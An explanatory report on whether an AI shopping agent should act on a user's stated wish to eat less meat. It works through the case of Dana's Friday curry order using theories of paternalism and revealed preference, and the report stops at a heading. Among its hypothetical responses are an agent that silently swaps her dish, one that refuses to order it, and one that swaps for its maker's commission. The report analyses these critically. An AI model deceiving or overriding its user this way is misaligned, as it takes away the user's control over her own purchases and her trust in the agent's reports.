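# When an AI Acts on a User's Wish to Eat Less Meat: Paternalism, Manipulation and Consent

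## Wanting to want less meat, and what an assistant can do about it

Many people who eat meat say they want to eat less of it. Software can take over part of their food shopping. A recommender ranks the dishes on a delivery app, an assistant plans the week's meals, and a shopping agent fills a basket and pays on the user's behalf. If the software has a record of the user's wish to cut down, it can still carry out whatever she asks for at dinner time, or it can act on the wish and steer her towards a meal with less meat.

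Whether this kind of steering helps the user is a question for moral philosophers as well as software designers. Critics call it paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice without her consent and for her own good, or manipulation, which means influencing her by bypassing or exploiting her judgement. Defenders reply that the wish to eat less meat is the user's own, so software that acts on it serves her rather than someone else's idea of a good diet. The dispute rests on an older one about what a person wants when her desires conflict.

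### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied the usual terms in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), and a course page from Pomona College collects his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a chicken curry tonight. The will, in Frankfurt's sense, is the first-order desire that moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as the wish not to be tempted by meat.

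Frankfurt then singles out the second-order volition, the desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. He gives the example of a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' cravings so that he can understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. Similarly, a vegetarian chef might want to crave steak so that she could season it better for her customers. She would have a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because she would not want the craving to make her eat steak. A meat-eater who wants her taste for lentils, rather than her taste for chicken, to determine what she eats does have a second-order volition. Frankfurt held that such volitions are essential to being a person. He called creatures that lack them wantons, and he counted all non-human animals, young children and some adults as wantons.

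Frankfurt's best-known cases are addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants not to want it, and takes it anyway. Frankfurt thinks he can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own". The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and the wanton addict has never considered whether he wants his craving. Wanting meat is rarely like an addiction, and a person who orders chicken could usually have ordered something else, so only the structure of these cases applies to diet.

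In this report, a person's reflective wish is a second-order desire about diet that she holds on reflection, and her request is what she asks for when she orders. Akrasia, the Greek word for weakness of will, means acting against one's own judgement of what it would be best to do. It overlaps with Frankfurt's distinction but is not the same, because akrasia is a conflict between an act and a judgement, while Frankfurt contrasts a desire with a desire about that desire. A woman who thinks the lentils would be better but orders the chicken is akratic. If she orders the chicken because she has decided since last week that her rule about meat was silly, she has changed her mind. An observer who sees only the order cannot tell which has happened.

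Purchase records hide other differences too. Three customers of a delivery app might each order meat four times a week but want different things. One wants to cut down and keeps failing, like the unwilling addict. Another is content with what she eats, either because she approves of her taste for meat or because she has never thought about it. Szczebyło, Halicka and colleagues (2022), in *Is Eating Less Meat Possible?*, surveyed 317 Polish city-dwellers aged 25 to 40 and found that 41% had never considered eating less meat, so content customers are common. The third is torn. She may believe that meat builds muscle but also that its fat is bad for her. Straessner and Hartmann (2023) observe in *Gradual behaviour change towards meat reduction* that such mixed beliefs can create inner tension over whether to cut down. Frankfurt's wanton addict also has conflicting desires, but a lecture handout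 from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) describes him as having no preference between them. The torn customer does care which desire she acts on, but she has not yet decided which it should be.

There is some evidence that people who are ready to eat less meat eat about as much of it as people who see no reason to cut down. Arnaudova, Brunner and Götze (2021), in *Examination of students' willingness to change behaviour regarding meat consumption*, surveyed 498 students in Switzerland in early 2018 and grouped them by their readiness to change. The "passive" students, who saw no reason to cut down, reported about 7.5 meals with meat a week. The "awoken" students, who were ready to cut down but lacked consistency, reported about 6.8. These figures are rough because the students answered in broad bands ("1–2", "3–4" and so on), but a gap of less than one meal a week would be hard to detect in anyone's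 shopping history.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies Frankfurt's distinction to social media recommender systems, which give the most weight to a user's behavioural history when ranking items. He reproduces a simplified scoring formula that adds up the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a share and the expected viewing time, each with its own weight, and subtracts for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. The formula covers what the user will do and what sort of item is on offer, but not what she would like to want. Brown argues that systems built on such signals frustrate their users' second-order desires. A food recommender that learned only from past orders would likewise treat someone trying and failing to eat less meat the same as someone content to eat it. If the user stated her wish, that would give the software a way to distinguish them.

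### How common the wish is, and how often it fails

In the European Union, 31% of people are willing to eat less meat, according to earlier sources cited in *Reducing meat consumption through default nudging* (Ardesch, Klaperski-van der Wal and colleagues, 2025). The share can be lower when a question asks for a firmer commitment. In October 2021, Laffan, Lades and Delaney asked 1,492 people, chosen to match the UK population in age, sex and ethnicity, whether they intended to cut down over the next four weeks (*Paths that lead astray*, 2023). About a fifth of the meat-eaters said "probably" or "definitely" yes. The paper cites an earlier British survey in which almost 34% were at least "somewhat likely" to cut down over four weeks, and a 2021 American poll in which 35% reported a conscious effort to eat less meat.

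Results from other surveys vary even more. *Perspectives of individuals on reducing meat consumption to mitigate climate change*, a scoping review, covers six studies that sort people by stage of change. Between 6% and 27% of respondents were contemplating a reduction, between 4% and 45% were preparing for one, and between 9% and 35% had already begun. The questions ranged from willingness to concrete plans, and only some set a deadline. *Reducing meat consumption*, a German survey report, describes a 2021 study in which German meat-eaters rated the statement that they could "imagine" eating less meat at an average of 4.68 on a scale from 1 to 7. This wording is soft, since people can imagine eating less meat without wishing or intending to. A reasonable reading of these figures is that a fifth to a third of people in a whole population want to eat less meat.

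Most people who intend to eat less meat have more than one reason. Among the British reducers, 73% named health, 63% the environment and 52% animal welfare. Those who named health were more likely than other reducers to want meat at a given meal, while those who named animal welfare were less likely to want it and more likely to regret eating it. None of these reasons predicted how often they ate meat.

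It is harder to establish how often people fail to act on this intention. Ardesch and colleagues write that half of the participants in one earlier study, and a third in another, did not change their eating to match their intention. The detailed results of the surveys just described do not give such a simple rate. Laffan and colleagues followed 633 people who meant to cut down. Each wrote notes on the previous day's breakfast, lunch and dinner, then reported for each meal whether they had wanted meat, what they had eaten, and whether they regretted it. Across 2,777 meals, they wanted meat at 33% and ate it at 27%, so they wanted meat but went without it at at least 6% of meals. They ate meat and regretted it at 12.5% of meals, which is nearly half of the meals at which they ate it.

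These are shares of meals, so we can't tell from them how many of the 633 people missed their goal. Not every meat meal is a lapse, either. Laffan and colleagues point out that someone may intend to eat less meat in general without ever meaning to give it up at Sunday dinner with the family, which is why they asked about regret. Regret is also an imperfect measure, since people who have already told a researcher that they mean to cut down may feel some pressure to say they regret eating meat.

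In Arnaudova and colleagues' results, 49% of the "awoken" students in Switzerland had not changed their meat-eating since they started university. This is the closest figure to a "half" in those results, but it compares present readiness with a change over several years, so a student who resolved last month to eat less meat would count as unchanged. *Testing a novel multicomponent intervention to reduce meat consumption in young men* gives the clearest count of people, though the trial was very small. In it, 16 men set themselves goals for the coming month, most of them to eat one to three fewer portions of meat a week. Nine said afterwards that they had met their goal, and seven said they had not. All of them had help from the trial's programme, so people without help might do worse. This evidence is enough to say that failure is common, but not to give a precise rate.

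The lapses follow a pattern. Laffan and colleagues found that reducers were more likely to want, eat and regret meat at dinner than at breakfast, in restaurants and cafés than at home, and on unusual occasions. All three outcomes were also more likely when reducers had cravings, when somebody else chose the food, and when they ate with a partner, friends or relatives. The link with company seemed to arise because the companions were eating meat themselves, since it disappeared once the researchers took that into account. These findings are correlational, but they suggest that a person is more likely to break her resolution when she orders dinner.

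The surveys behind all these figures ask whether people are willing or intend to eat less meat, but intending to eat less is different from wishing to want less. A man whose doctor has told him to give up bacon may intend to do it and still be happy with his appetite for bacon. Ardesch and colleagues come close to asking about akrasia when they have people rate how far they think it would be better for them to eat more vegetarian meals "but I fail to do so". Laffan and colleagues come close to what Frankfurt describes when they record people wanting meat that they had resolved to eat less of. It is unknown how many meat-eaters have a reflective wish in the strict sense.

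### Dana's Friday order

Dana wants to eat less meat. In January she tells her shopping agent that she wants at most two meat meals a week. On a Friday some weeks later, having already eaten two meat meals that week, she asks it to order a chicken curry.

Suppose that the agent keeps what she said in January, that it can count her meat meals from her orders, and that it can pay with her stored card, with or without a final confirmation from her. Each of these abilities changes what it can do on Friday. Without the memory, it can only order the curry. If Dana has to approve a list of items before any payment, it can hardly replace a dish unnoticed. The counting is less simple than it sounds, because the agent has no record of what she ate at a friend's house, and somebody must decide whether fish counts. (Laffan and colleagues counted red meat, pork and poultry.)

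In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) argue that an AI system assists people when it enables them to better advance the plans and projects that matter to them. One of their examples is an older adult who uses a virtual assistant for grocery shopping. If Dana's limit is part of such a plan, the agent has a reason to look beyond Friday's request. London and Heidari reject an earlier definition, on which a machine assists a person when the two work towards a goal the person has set. Promptly delivering the chicken curry would meet that definition, but they consider it too broad because trivial goals that have little to do with the person's well-being can also satisfy it. They also include unjustified paternalism, along with deception, coercion, exploitation and domination, among the ways AI can fail the people it deals with, so the agent's designers have a reason to be careful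 about how it acts on the limit.

The agent could respond in seven ways, which become more forceful down the list:

1. It orders the chicken curry.
2. It orders the chicken curry and mentions that this takes her over her limit.
3. It asks her, before ordering, whether she wants to go over her limit.
4. It shows her a list of curries with a vegetarian one at the top and the chicken one below it.
5. It puts a vegetarian curry in the basket, tells her so, and orders it unless she objects.
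6. It replaces the chicken curry with a vegetarian one and does not tell her.
7. It refuses to order the chicken curry.

A more "forceful" response is one that makes it harder for Dana to get the dish she asked for, so the list does not rank the responses by how wrong they are. If the assistant refuses to order the dish, Dana knows and can ring the restaurant herself, but she discovers a silent swap only when she opens the box, or never, if the substitute is good enough.

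### Which responses are paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions for paternalism in his *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, *Paternalism*. Doing or omitting something is paternalistic towards a person if it interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy, if the person has not consented, and if the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

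The table applies these conditions to Dana, assuming that her statement in January did not amount to consent and that the agent's designers aim only at her own good.

| Response | Does it interfere? | Is it paternalism? |
|---|---|---|
| Order it | No | No |
| Order it and mention the limit | No; it adds information | No |
| Ask first | Barely; she has a question to answer | Barely |
| List a vegetarian curry first | Disputed; every dish is still there | Disputed |
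| Vegetarian curry unless she objects | Yes, though she can undo it | Yes, in a mild form |
| Swap silently | Yes, by deception | Yes |
| Refuse | Yes, if the agent controls her own account | Yes |

Dworkin calls interference the hardest of his conditions to define. His clear cases are threats of bodily compulsion, lies, withholding information that a person has a right to have, and imposing requirements or conditions. The silent swap is one of these, since Dana has a right to know what she is paying for. Refusal is less clear. Dworkin asks whether a wife limits her husband's liberty at all when she hides her sleeping pills from him because he is at risk of suicide, given that the pills are hers. But Dana owns the money and the account, so an agent that refuses to spend her money as she asks has placed a condition on its use.

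Asking first resembles what philosophers call soft paternalism. In the standard example, which Dworkin takes from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he does not speak the language. The soft paternalist would stop him just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does and still wants to. An agent that asks Dana whether she remembers her limit, and orders the chicken when she says yes, does the same with much less force, because it can ask without holding her back.

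Putting the vegetarian dish at the top of the list is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts people's choices without removing any option or changing prices much. A cafeteria that places healthy food at eye level is a textbook case. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made the idea influential, call it paternalistic because it aims at the chooser's good and libertarian because it leaves every option available. So a nudge can be paternalistic in their sense even when it doesn't meet Dworkin's first condition. Sunstein also counts reminders as nudges, so the agent that only mentions the limit would be nudging too.

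Dana asked for chicken, and the agent replaced it with a vegetarian curry that goes through unless she objects. This is closer to a substitution with notice than to an ordinary default, meaning what happens if a person makes no active choice. When an employer enrols staff in a pension plan automatically, the default fills a gap, because the employees had not chosen anything. Dana had already chosen and was left to reverse the agent's change, which is why the curry is listed in the table as interference.

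Dworkin's consent condition for paternalism is met when the person has not agreed, even if she never objected. Dana's ignorance of a silent swap is therefore no defence of it, since someone who doesn't know what is happening has neither agreed nor refused. Whether what Dana said in January counts as agreement depends on what she meant by it. She may have been describing herself, asking for reminders, or giving the agent a standing instruction to apply later even against her request. If she explicitly told it to refuse a third meat meal, then a refusal on Friday is not paternalism under Dworkin's conditions.

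The condition about motive also excludes responses that aren't meant to benefit the user. An agent that swaps the curry because the vegetarian one earns the agent's maker a larger commission is deceiving Dana, but it isn't acting paternalistically. Mixed motives are harder to classify, and Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" makes the condition too strong.

Another of his distinctions applies to the three customers who look alike. A weak paternalist thinks it legitimate to interfere with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, as when the law makes someone who prefers safety to convenience wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist is also willing to override ends that he considers mistaken. If an agent withholds Dana's curry to protect her limit, that is weak paternalism, provided the limit really is her end. Doing the same to the content eater would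 be strong paternalism, since eating less meat was never her end. The torn eater's case cannot be classified yet, because she has not settled on an end to protect.

Some philosophers define paternalism more broadly. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines interference for a person's own good as paternalistic if it is against her will, without her consent, or contrary to her "values, preferences, or desires". Under that definition, the refusal that Dana herself requested in January could still be paternalistic on Friday, because it goes against what she wants for dinner.

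## The case for serving the reflective wish

An agent that orders Dana's chicken curry without comment gives her what she asked for on Friday. On the view that it should serve her reflective wish, the agent has still let her down, because she said in January how she wants to eat and got no help when she needed it. Brown argues for a view of this kind about social media in *Recommended Selves*, and most of his argument carries over to food.

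### Acting on the desires one endorses

Brown starts from authenticity, or being true to oneself. He thinks authenticity, like happiness, has several dimensions, so a person can be more authentic than her neighbour in one respect and less so in another. One dimension, which he calls volitional alignment, is acting on desires one endorses on reflection. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire, and she really wants to paint.

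Brown holds that our second-order desires make us who we really are, even when we don't act on them. On his view, people who give in to a bad habit are not being themselves, however often they do it. If he is right, Dana's long history of eating chicken for dinner does not show that her wish to eat less meat is any less her own. The rest of the argument depends on giving the reflective wish this standing, which some philosophers doubt it deserves.

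Brown then describes how a social media recommender chooses what to show. It removes posts that break the platform's rules and narrows the rest, perhaps millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. It scores these mainly by how similar users responded to similar posts in the past, then adjusts the order so that, for example, one account doesn't fill the user's screen.

The same behaviour can have very different explanations. Brown imagines someone who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. The software records the same twelve seconds whether she enjoys such videos and wants more of them, thinks they are a waste of time and watched only because this one caught her eye, hated it, or looked away because her spouse was talking to her.

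### What a purchase reveals

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about purchases when he criticized the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson had introduced in 1938. According to the theory, if a person could have had either of two things and chose one, her choice reveals that she does not prefer the other. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that this presumes too little, because there are other ways to learn what people prefer than watching them choose, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare may be only one. Brown illustrates the problem with a smoker. Someone who sees him light a cigarette can't tell, without asking him, whether he is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed that he bought another pack.

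Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, puts the objection in formal terms. Revealed preference theory assumes that people have a single source of motivation, so one ranking of the options explains all their choices. Silva-Leander gives each person two rankings. One reflects her own inclinations, and the other, which Sen called a "metaranking", reflects what she would like her preference to be. Each pattern of choice then fits several combinations of rankings, so an observer cannot infer her preferences from her choices with certainty. Silva-Leander is mainly interested in moral reasons that the members of a group share, but the same difficulty applies to a private wish about diet. If a customer can have chicken or lentils and orders the chicken, at least three combinations of rankings fit her choice.

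| Her appetite favours | Her reflective wish favours | What the order of chicken means |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Chicken | She is content with what she eats |
| Chicken | Lentils | She has lapsed |
| Lentils | Chicken | She has kept a resolution, perhaps to eat more protein |

A longer record of orders is of limited help. Sen points out that people like variety, so a single choice is the wrong thing to examine, but over a longer period it is hard to tell inconsistency from a change of taste. If Dana orders lentils on Tuesday and chicken on Friday, she may have lapsed, changed her mind or not wanted lentils twice in one week.

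Sen also warned against inferring that a choice improved someone's welfare just because she made it voluntarily. A draft chapter on rational choice and addiction, *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, traces this warning to a 1973 paper in which he separated several uses of the word "preference". Economists use the word both for what a person chooses and for what makes her life go well.

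Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, find a similar confusion in research on recommender systems. The usual justification for these systems is that they estimate users' preferences and then recommend items that are good for those users. Khosrowi and Beck argue that this justification has no foundation because the field lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Defenders of the reflective wish likewise need to explain why satisfying the wish, rather than the craving, makes Dana better off.

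Brown concludes that recommenders work against users' second-order desires by design. He means that engineers built the systems on signals that can't reveal such desires, not that they intended this result. "Against" is too strong for users who are content with their taste for meat, since they lose nothing when an app predicts it correctly. But the design does work against users whose behaviour differs from their wishes, such as someone who keeps trying and failing to eat less meat.

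### Following past orders is also steering

Food software already draws on more than past behaviour. According to *A Lay User Explainable Food Recommendation System* (2026), food recommenders generally use recipe content, eating history or dietary preferences. But even when a system accounts for stated limits, behaviour may still be the standard of success. *UMAMI* (2026), a set of tests for such systems, includes a task that gives the software a person's health conditions, her nutrient limits and a record of what she ate on one occasion. The software must choose among photographs of eight foods, four of which respect the limits. What the person later reported eating determines which of those four count as relevant. A system can therefore do well by finding the permitted foods she already eats, whether or not she wishes she ate them.

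*Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (2025) describes comments that iFood, the largest food delivery platform in Latin America, collected from its customers. They agreed that the ranking of items reflected their tastes, but said that the app failed to address their specific needs. The paper does not specify whether those needs included eating less meat.

An agent that learned only from Dana's old baskets would keep putting chicken in the new ones. It has to put something at the top of the list, and whatever it puts there affects what she buys next. So it would be steering her, even if its makers said they were only giving her what she likes and leaving any steering to others.

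Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app lists first whichever kind of dish Dana has ordered most, meat or vegetarian, and that she orders the kind listed first on seven evenings out of ten. If six of her last ten dinners contained meat, the app lists meat first and she orders it on seven of the next ten evenings. If only four did, the app lists vegetarian dishes first and she orders meat on three. Her tastes are the same in both cases, but a difference of two meat dinners has grown to four, and the new orders seem to confirm that the app's ranking was right for her.

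Real customers are less pliable than this, but the loop is familiar. In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) describes recommenders as influencing behaviour through positive feedback, and notes that this influence is often the main purpose of commercial designs. He cites an experiment in which people who used their phone's next-word suggestions wrote shorter, more predictable messages. The experiment doesn't show whether an app that predicts people will choose meat also makes them eat more of it.

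This argument applies to suggestions, rankings and automatic reorders, where the software must choose a default and the company is still responsible for that choice if it uses past orders. It is a much weaker objection to carrying out Friday's request, because Dana named the chicken curry herself and an agent that orders it is not steering her.

### An experiment with news articles

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when software aims at what people would ideally want. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later.

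The researchers used these answers to train two sets of models. From a person's "read now" and "save for later" ratings of 42 articles, one set predicted how much she actually wanted to read each of the remaining ten, and the other predicted how much she would ideally want to. The models were moderately accurate. The article they ranked first was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for an article picked at random.

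In the preregistered main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the same 42 posts, and each then received a recommendation for one of the remaining ten articles. Depending on their group, participants got the article that the models predicted they most wanted to read, the one that the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Both kinds of personal recommendation did better than the random one on every measure. The two sets of models chose the same article for many participants, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom the choices differed.

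| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt that the company had their best interest at heart (1–7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
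| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences are statistically significant, and ten of the researchers' eleven predictions were correct. The incorrect one was that the articles people actually wanted would leave them keener to read similar ones. The most useful result for a defender of the reflective wish is that the articles people enjoyed more were not the ones that left them feeling better off, so a company that counted only clicks would have chosen the wrong articles by its users' own account.

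The experiment also complicates Brown's claim that behaviour can't reveal second-order desires. Participants in the main study never said what they ideally wanted. The models predicted it from their "read now" and "save for later" ratings, which was possible because the first 898 people had rated their ideals directly. So some signals can help predict users' ideals, provided that a sample of users is asked about theirs. In a shopping app, recipes that a customer saves but never cooks might be a similar signal.

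The results come from a single session with a single article, and they rely on participants' own reports of how they felt. An article someone would "ideally" want to read may also be one she would read if she had more time, which is weaker than wishing she wanted to read it. Participants also gave up little by following their ideals. Among those of the first 898 people whose two recommendations would have differed, the article chosen for their ideals scored only about 4 points lower on what they actually wanted, but about 15 points higher on what they ideally wanted. Someone who craves chicken and gets lentils may give up more, because much of the point of dinner is to enjoy it.

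### Later tests, and the gap on food

More recent work has mostly studied what people read. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young social media users found alternatives based on their stated preferences more satisfying and more socially appropriate than feeds based on their behaviour. They blamed the gap between their stated preferences and their behaviour on a conflict between platforms' incentives and users' values.

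*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 users of a news service with what they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. The match was still 62% when the researchers shuffled the stated interests among users, so the statements added some information but not a great deal. The overlap between all the categories a user stated and those they clicked on most was small, at 0.23 on a scale where 1 means the two sets are identical. The researchers take this as a sign that stated interests capture a person's main orientation but miss much of the variety in what they read. A defender of the reflective wish could add that clicks are the wrong standard if some of them are lapses. Even so, the result suggests that an agent needs both kinds of information, since Dana's limit determines how often she eats meat but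 doesn't show whether she likes aubergine.

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, first elicited people's preferences and then had them choose with personalised recommendations. When the algorithm optimised for the user's utility alone, people chose options with a higher expected value. This supports asking people what they want, but he did not test what happens when they want one thing and wish they wanted another.

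The closest work on food, *Supporting The Many Lives of Personal Data with Rebite* (2026), describes journal software that turns users' stated goals into things to measure. People arrived with vague aims such as losing weight. For one woman this meant eating fewer calories, and the software added fibre to her measures. She accepted it out of curiosity and later found it useful. Other users had goals that the available measures could not capture, and the paper stresses the value of letting people adjust the set-up. A wish to eat less meat is similarly vague. An agent has to turn it into a rule about portions or meals, and the user may not recognise that rule as hers until she has seen it.

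No experiment appears to have randomly assigned shoppers to an agent that follows their past purchases or to one that follows their stated wish to eat less meat, then asked them weeks later which they preferred. Until someone runs one, the case for following the stated wish when buying food rests on Brown's argument and an analogy with news.

### Controls and explanations in a shopping app

Brown's remedy is to make recommenders controllable and explainable. The most modest form of control is a survey asking users what they would like to see more of. A larger change would let them replace the platform's ranking with one from an outside organisation they trust. Brown also considers recommenders that users could instruct in ordinary conversation, which have become easier to build. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a study of hotel recommendations,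 observes that conversational recommenders based on language models again ask users what they need instead of inferring it from past behaviour.

In a shopping app, Dana could type that she wants at most two meat meals a week. The app could show her the rule it will apply, including whether fish counts as meat, and let her correct it. It could then use her limit to set how often it suggests meat and her past orders to choose which dishes. A health charity or a vegetarian society could offer its own ranking of the supermarket's stock, and she could switch to that.

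Explanations matter to Brown because unexplained recommendations can mislead people about themselves. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and sees less of her family as a result. Similarly, if Dana's app keeps showing her steak because her neighbours order a lot of it, she may decide that she is hopeless at cutting down. A label such as "You ordered this in March" or "popular near you" would let her see whether a suggestion was based on her own orders or her neighbours'. Explanations may also make the help more welcome. *A Lay User Explainable Food Recommendation System* cites research in which users were more satisfied with explanations that showed them how to achieve their goals.

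Brown admits two difficulties with user control. Many users ignore platform settings because they see no value in them, although he notes that this finding concerns buttons such as "see fewer posts like this", not recommenders that users can talk to. Control can also stop people from discovering what they want. If an app suggests only what its user has asked for, it will never prompt a contented meat-eater to wonder whether she would like to eat differently. Brown's answer is to let the software point out patterns and ask about them. A food app might tell a customer that she often saves vegetarian recipes and ask whether she would like to see more, leaving her to say whether she has the wish at all.

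### Would users accept being overridden?

An experiment by Khambatta and colleagues suggests that a recommendation can help even people who would have turned it down, but does not show that users would accept being overridden. Participants chose between a recommended article and a random one from the same ten. Of those whose recommendation was based on their ideals, 60% preferred the random article. The researchers then had everyone read the recommended article anyway. The articles chosen for people's ideals left them feeling better off than the other articles did, and this advantage did not differ significantly between those who had chosen to read their article and those who had not. But this was a single session with paid survey participants, and nobody asked them whether they minded, whereas Dana is hungry and spending her own money, and might mind a good deal.

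Defenders of this view can reply that serving the reflective wish seldom requires overriding anyone. When Dana opens the app without a dish in mind, or asks for a week's meals, she hasn't requested a particular dish that the agent would have to override, and her stated wish is a better guide than a history she regrets. When she does ask for chicken, the agent can mention her limit or ask whether she wants to exceed it. This reply succeeds, but it narrows the view, because neither Brown's argument nor the experiment supports a silent swap or a refusal unless Dana has agreed to it.

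People's willingness to keep using a service is better evidence of acceptance than how they feel after reading one article. In the experiment, that willingness rose only from 3.30 to 3.48, and both figures are below the midpoint of the scale. A more convincing test would be to give shoppers an agent that follows their wish, let them switch it off at any time, and count how many still have it on after several months. Some people do keep to binding limits on their screen time, but they set those limits themselves.

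## The case for steering with an easy way out

Brown's argument covers only people who wish they wanted something different. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend steering people whether or not they have such a wish. Their view, libertarian paternalism, is that whoever arranges other people's options should steer them towards what will leave them better off, while keeping every option open and easy to take.

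### Something has to come first

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food in the way she thinks best for them, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own. Opponents of paternalism would favor the last option, but Sunstein and Thaler doubt that she can carry it out, because a customer who takes an apple when the fruit comes first and a cake when the cakes do has no firm preference for her to follow. Few people would defend a random or harmful order, so she may as well arrange the food for her customers' good.

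The makers of a delivery app are in the cafeteria director's position, because the app has to list some dish first. The cafeteria example shows that influence is unavoidable, but not, as Sunstein and Thaler conclude, that a form of paternalism is. An app that lists dishes alphabetically affects what people order, but it isn't paternalistic even in their sense, because its makers aren't trying to do anyone good. The makers could decline to use their influence for their customers' good, though they would then have to explain what they are using it for.

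Defaults can have large effects even on important decisions. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, cite a study of American pensions in which initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% once employees had to opt out rather than opt in. Sunstein and Thaler also compare car insurance in two states. New Jersey's standard policy was cheap and excluded the right to sue, and about 20% of drivers paid more to get it. Pennsylvania's standard policy cost more and included the right, and 75% of drivers kept it. People may stick with a default because they take it as advice, put off changing it, value what they already have, or never had a clear preference.

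Sunstein and Thaler accept that most adults know which ice cream they like well enough to ignore a default. Someone who has eaten curry for twenty years probably also knows which curries she likes. She is less likely to have a settled view on how many of this month's dinners should contain meat, so a default may influence that choice more.

An app could avoid setting a default by making every customer say whether she wants meat before it shows her any dishes. Thaler and Sunstein think this is paternalistic too, because it forces a choice on people who would rather not make one. In the pension case, making employees choose raised enrolment above the opt-in level, but by less than automatic enrolment did.

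The view also needs a standard for "better off". In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure it as objectively as possible, so they counted a choice as inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. In their book *Nudge* (2008), they ask instead that steering make choosers better off "as judged by themselves", a criterion the economist Robert Sugden disputes. Medical evidence could justify steering a man who loves bacon under an objective standard, but if he is the judge, his enjoyment of it has to count too.

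### How easy the way out has to be

Sunstein and Thaler treat freedom of choice as a matter of degree, which depends on how burdensome it is to opt out. Drivers can ignore a seat-belt law if they are willing to pay the fine, and the smaller the expected fine, the closer the law comes to leaving them free. Someone who cares most about freedom will make opting out almost effortless, while someone confident about what is good for people will make it harder. Putting the fruit before the desserts barely inconveniences dessert-eaters, while moving the desserts to another part of the room makes them walk. Some would welcome the walk, because they would eat a dessert in front of them but could resist with a little help.

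Sunstein and Thaler therefore suggest two cafeteria lines, one with everything and one with fewer unhealthy foods. A shopping app could copy this with a "less meat" mode, and Dana in effect joined the less tempting line in January. Sunstein and Thaler acknowledge the weakness that people will be tempted to join the line with everything, and on Friday Dana could switch back to the full menu in a second.

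Their example closest to Dana's case is Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme that Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi. Employees agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise, and can leave at any time. At the first company to use it, those who joined raised their savings from 3.5% to 11.6% of their pay in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. A food app could similarly invite users to give up one more meat meal each month. This would probably be harder to stick to, because users would be giving up something they are used to rather than part of a raise they have never had.

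### Choice engines

Sunstein has extended the view to AI in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), at greater length in *Brave New World?* (2024; published in a law journal in 2025), and in *Liberal AI* (2026). A choice engine, in his sense, uses information a person gives about herself and her preferences to recommend what she should choose. Someone buying a laptop might enter her budget, the weight she can carry and the battery life she needs. A choice engine doesn't have to use AI, but AI makes it easier to fit the advice to the person.

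Sunstein wants choice engines to supply missing information and correct behavioural biases. He is particularly concerned with internalities, the harms people do to their future selves. For example, a fuel-efficient car might cost $800 more today but save $8,000 over ten years. A buyer who turns it down out of present bias, giving too little weight to the future, leaves her later self to pay for the extra petrol. A meat-eater's internalities might include worse health and regret the next morning. Sunstein acknowledges that he is assuming the buyer and her later self are the same person. If a person is really a series of selves, each with its own interests, it is less clear that neglecting the later ones is a mistake.

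The case for personalisation rests on evidence that treating everyone alike can help the wrong people. Sunstein cites research in which calorie labels had less effect on people with self-control problems than on people without them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks showed a similar pattern, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. A measure can therefore make choices healthier on average and still leave people worse off, if it changes the diets of people who didn't need to change and only shames those who did. If an engine could identify the people who wanted help, it could leave everyone else alone.

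He also insists that people keep a lot of freedom to choose, because they care about different things. A shopper may know that lentils would be better for her heart and still reasonably prefer chicken on her birthday.

### What Dana's agent may do

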